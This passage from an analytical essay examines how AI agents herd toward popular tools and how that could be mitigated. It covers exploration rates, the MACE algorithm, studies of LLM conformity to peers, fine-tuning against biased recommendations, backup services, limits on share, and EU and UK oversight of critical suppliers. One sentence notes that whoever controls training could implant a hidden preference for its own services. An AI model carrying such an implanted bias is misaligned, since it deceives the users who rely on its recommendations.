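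Random choice lowers the success rate when adequate tools differ in quality. Suppose five tools all pass the filter but succeed 99, 95, 90, 85 and 80% of the time. An agent that picks evenly among them succeeds 89.8% of the time, about nine points below one that always uses the best. With reliable performance data, it could instead pick at random from the tools within five points of the best. It would then split its calls between two services and succeed 97% of the time.

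A host can adopt this method without help from registries or model developers, though it requires an extra model call. The host could also draw once per job, so that an agent doesn't switch providers halfway through. Providers can still game the method by listing ten copies of one service, which gives them ten chances in the draw, or by exaggerating what a tool can do, which may get it past the filter.

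### How slowly exploration evens out use

Agents could instead follow popularity most of the time and explore occasionally. Suppose a fraction e of choices is random among N equally good services, and the rest go to services in proportion to their shares. A service with share s then gets the next choice with probability

e/N + (1 − e)s.

After t choices, one more choice moves the share by about 1/t of the difference between this probability and s. The expected change is therefore

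(1/t) × [e/N + (1 − e)s − s] = −(e/t) × (s − 1/N).

The expected gap from an equal share shrinks in proportion to t^(−e), where t is the total number of choices, so halving the gap takes 2^(1/e) times as many choices.

| Random choices (per cent) | Growth in total choices needed to halve the gap |
|---|---|
| 50 | 4-fold |
| 20 | 32-fold |
| 10 | 1,024-fold |
| 5 | about a million-fold |

If weather service A has 500 of the first 1,000 uses, 10% exploration will lower its expected share from 50% to 35% only after about a million uses. An α of 0.9 without exploration would lower it just as slowly.

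Exploration helps even less when the feedback is steeper. With two equal services and an α of 2, at least half of all choices would have to be random to restore an even split. If 10% were random, the leader would keep about 95% of the use. The other service would still get about 5%, whereas without exploration it would eventually get none.

The correction is slow mainly because old choices stay in the count forever. If a leaderboard counted only the past 30 days and traffic were steady, 10% exploration would halve the gap in about 100 days. According to Abeliuk and colleagues, Lerman and Hogg tested a related change with people and found that listing items by how recently someone had recommended them made outcomes less unequal and more predictable. Recent counts are easier to fake, though, because a cheat has to beat only the leader's count for the past month.

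Exploration may be more useful for learning which tools are good. If agents make 10,000 calls and choose 10% of them at random among five services, each service gets about 200 random trials, enough to estimate a success rate near 90% to within about four points. Everyone benefits from the results, but each user would rather let someone else try the unknown tool. A platform that runs many agents could divide the trials among them and share the results.

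Agents need more than an instruction to explore. Choi and colleagues gave models statistics about possible collaborators and told them to balance trying new ones with using those that had done well. These models often did worse than choosing at random. The researchers then used the same statistics in an algorithm called MACE. It estimates how helpful each collaborator will be, based on the collaborator's past success, how much its answer differs from the agent's own and from other agents' answers, and how far the discussion has gone. MACE then adds a bonus for collaborators whose value is still uncertain and picks the one with the highest total.

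MACE improved performance substantially, and what it learned carried over to new benchmarks. The researchers also prove that, in a simplified model, its expected losses from poor choices grow only slightly faster than the square root of the number of rounds. If a rule always picks the collaborator with the best record so far, its losses can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. But MACE needs a measure of how good each answer was, which is easier to get from benchmarks than from ordinary work.

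### The cost of resisting the crowd

Model developers and users could also try to make agents rely less on others' choices. Letting agents read more options and using stronger models both reduced herding in the song experiment, but neither reliably produced self-correction. Directly instructing agents to discount the crowd can also make them ignore it when it is right, and tests that include only misleading crowds can't detect this.

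Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, measured how often 23 open models gave up correct answers after other models disagreed. Each model answered a question alone, then again after reading that four other models agreed on a different answer. When the four were wrong, the models switched to the group's answer in 22.8% of the cases they had originally got right on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, and in 71.0% on SimpleQA, which asks for facts without offering options.

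Hussain and Nielbo score each remedy on two measures. Resistance is how often a model keeps a correct answer when its peers are wrong, and receptivity is how often it corrects a wrong answer when they are right. Reflection, the strongest published method they tested, raised resistance on MMLU by 7.9 points but lowered receptivity by 15.3. To avoid this trade-off, they wrote their own instruction, which told models to decide on the merits and change their answer only for a reason they could name. It still lowered receptivity by 10.7 points while raising resistance by 4.9.

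Reflection therefore improves accuracy only if the model is right and its peers are wrong at least about twice as often as the reverse. If a model is right 75% of the time and its errors are independent of its peers', the peers must be right less than about 61% of the time. With more reliable peers, Reflection would make the model less accurate.

In subjects where the model could work out the answer itself, such as mathematics and physics, reasoning before answering raised resistance by 7.2 points and receptivity by 9.6. It had no clear effect on either in subjects that depend on recall. A correct derivation gives the model new evidence about who is right, whereas an instruction only changes how much weight it gives to its peers.

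Choosing between unfamiliar tools is more like recall, since an agent can't work out by reasoning alone whether a weather service is accurate. But it could check by asking the service about a day whose weather it already knows. Hussain and Nielbo expect external checks like this to avoid the trade-off, though they haven't tested them. They also showed their models scripted answers from peers rather than download counts, so the trade-off may be larger or smaller for tools.

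*A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) tested six models that operate software through its visual interface. Reasoning weakened the effect of default options but strengthened the effect of social cues. In the song experiment, by contrast, reasoning models followed the counts less than other models. A developer would therefore have to test each model with the signals it will encounter.

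Training can reduce an agent's bias more than a warning in its prompt can. *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026) reports that a defensive prompt raised GPT-4o's accuracy on biased recommendation tasks by up to 21%. Fine-tuning models on examples of objective choices brought very large gains, and some of the trained models did better on biased inputs than the original models had on clean ones. According to the same study, anyone who controls the training could use similar methods to implant a preference. For example, a company could train its model to ignore download counts but favour the company's own services.

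### Backups and limits on share

A backup service limits the harm from an outage whether the main service became popular through luck, quality or a platform's defaults. An agent's developer can set one up without anyone else's cooperation. To prevent the chain of overloads described earlier, each agent can have its own randomly ordered list of backups. If A fails and its 200 agents pick at random from the other four services, each service gets about 50 more agents, and a number far from 50 is very unlikely.

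An unused backup may not work when an agent needs it. Its access key may have expired, or it may return temperatures in Celsius to an agent that expects Fahrenheit. If A is down 1% of the time and the backup works 95% of the time, the agent has no forecast 0.05% of the time. With an expired key, it has no forecast 1% of the time, the same as with no backup. An agent that makes 20 calls a day and sends 5% of them to its backup will usually discover such a fault within a few days. Those calls also serve as exploration and give the smaller service some regular business.

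The experiments by Blankenstein and colleagues and by Wang recorded which tool a model called, but not what it did when a call failed. To test backups, researchers could switch off the leading service without warning and measure how many agents recover, how long they take and which services they switch to. They should also include failures that return a plausible but wrong answer, because an agent that doesn't notice the failure won't switch.

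An organisation that runs many agents could also limit the share of calls that any one service receives. The earlier formula for spare capacity gives a rough limit. For example, if every service can handle 50% more than its normal load, the limit is a third. Organisations wouldn't need to coordinate, because if each one kept a service below a third of its own calls, that service would also receive less than a third of the total.

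A limit forces some agents to use worse tools. If the best service succeeds 99% of the time and its rivals 95%, moving two thirds of all calls to the rivals lowers the overall success rate by about 2.7 percentage points. Providers could evade the limit by selling one service under several names, so the limit would have to apply to owners and their shared suppliers. Even a strict limit may leave the main problem unsolved. In Kohli's market simulation, the shared risk rules mattered more than the number of providers.

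### Supervising critical suppliers

Some dependencies are too widespread for one customer to manage. A bank can arrange a second cloud provider, but it can't see how many other banks have chosen the same one. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, helps financial regulators find out by requiring financial firms to keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers. Firms must also consider the risk of concentration and plan how to leave any supplier that supports a critical function.

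European regulators use this information to designate critical suppliers, which they oversee directly. Their first list, published in November 2025, has 19 companies. It includes the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. The overseers can inspect a supplier and recommend changes. If the supplier ignores the recommendations, national regulators can, as a last resort, require financial firms to stop using its service. Doing this to a hub would cause the kind of disruption the law aims to prevent, unless customers already had working alternatives.

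The United Kingdom's critical third parties regime also took effect in January 2025. The Treasury can designate a supplier whose failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The Bank of England and the two main financial regulators can then require the supplier to test its resilience and report serious incidents. The rules bind only designated suppliers, so their coverage depends on how quickly the Treasury designates new ones as firms adopt new technology.

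Both regimes apply to finance, so neither would directly help a delivery company whose agents all use one weather service. Firms can also sometimes avoid the stricter European requirements by classifying a function as not critical. Designation could even increase a supplier's lead if customers treat it as a sign of safety.

These regimes find dependencies largely through contracts, so they can also miss tools that agents choose for themselves. A bank's register will include its cloud provider and probably the company whose model runs its agents. But if an agent finds a free service in a public registry and starts calling it thousands of times a day, the bank may have no contract to record. The bank could make the dependence visible again by restricting its agents to a list of approved tools. If many banks approved the same few tools, however, use would become concentrated on them even without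 a popularity signal.
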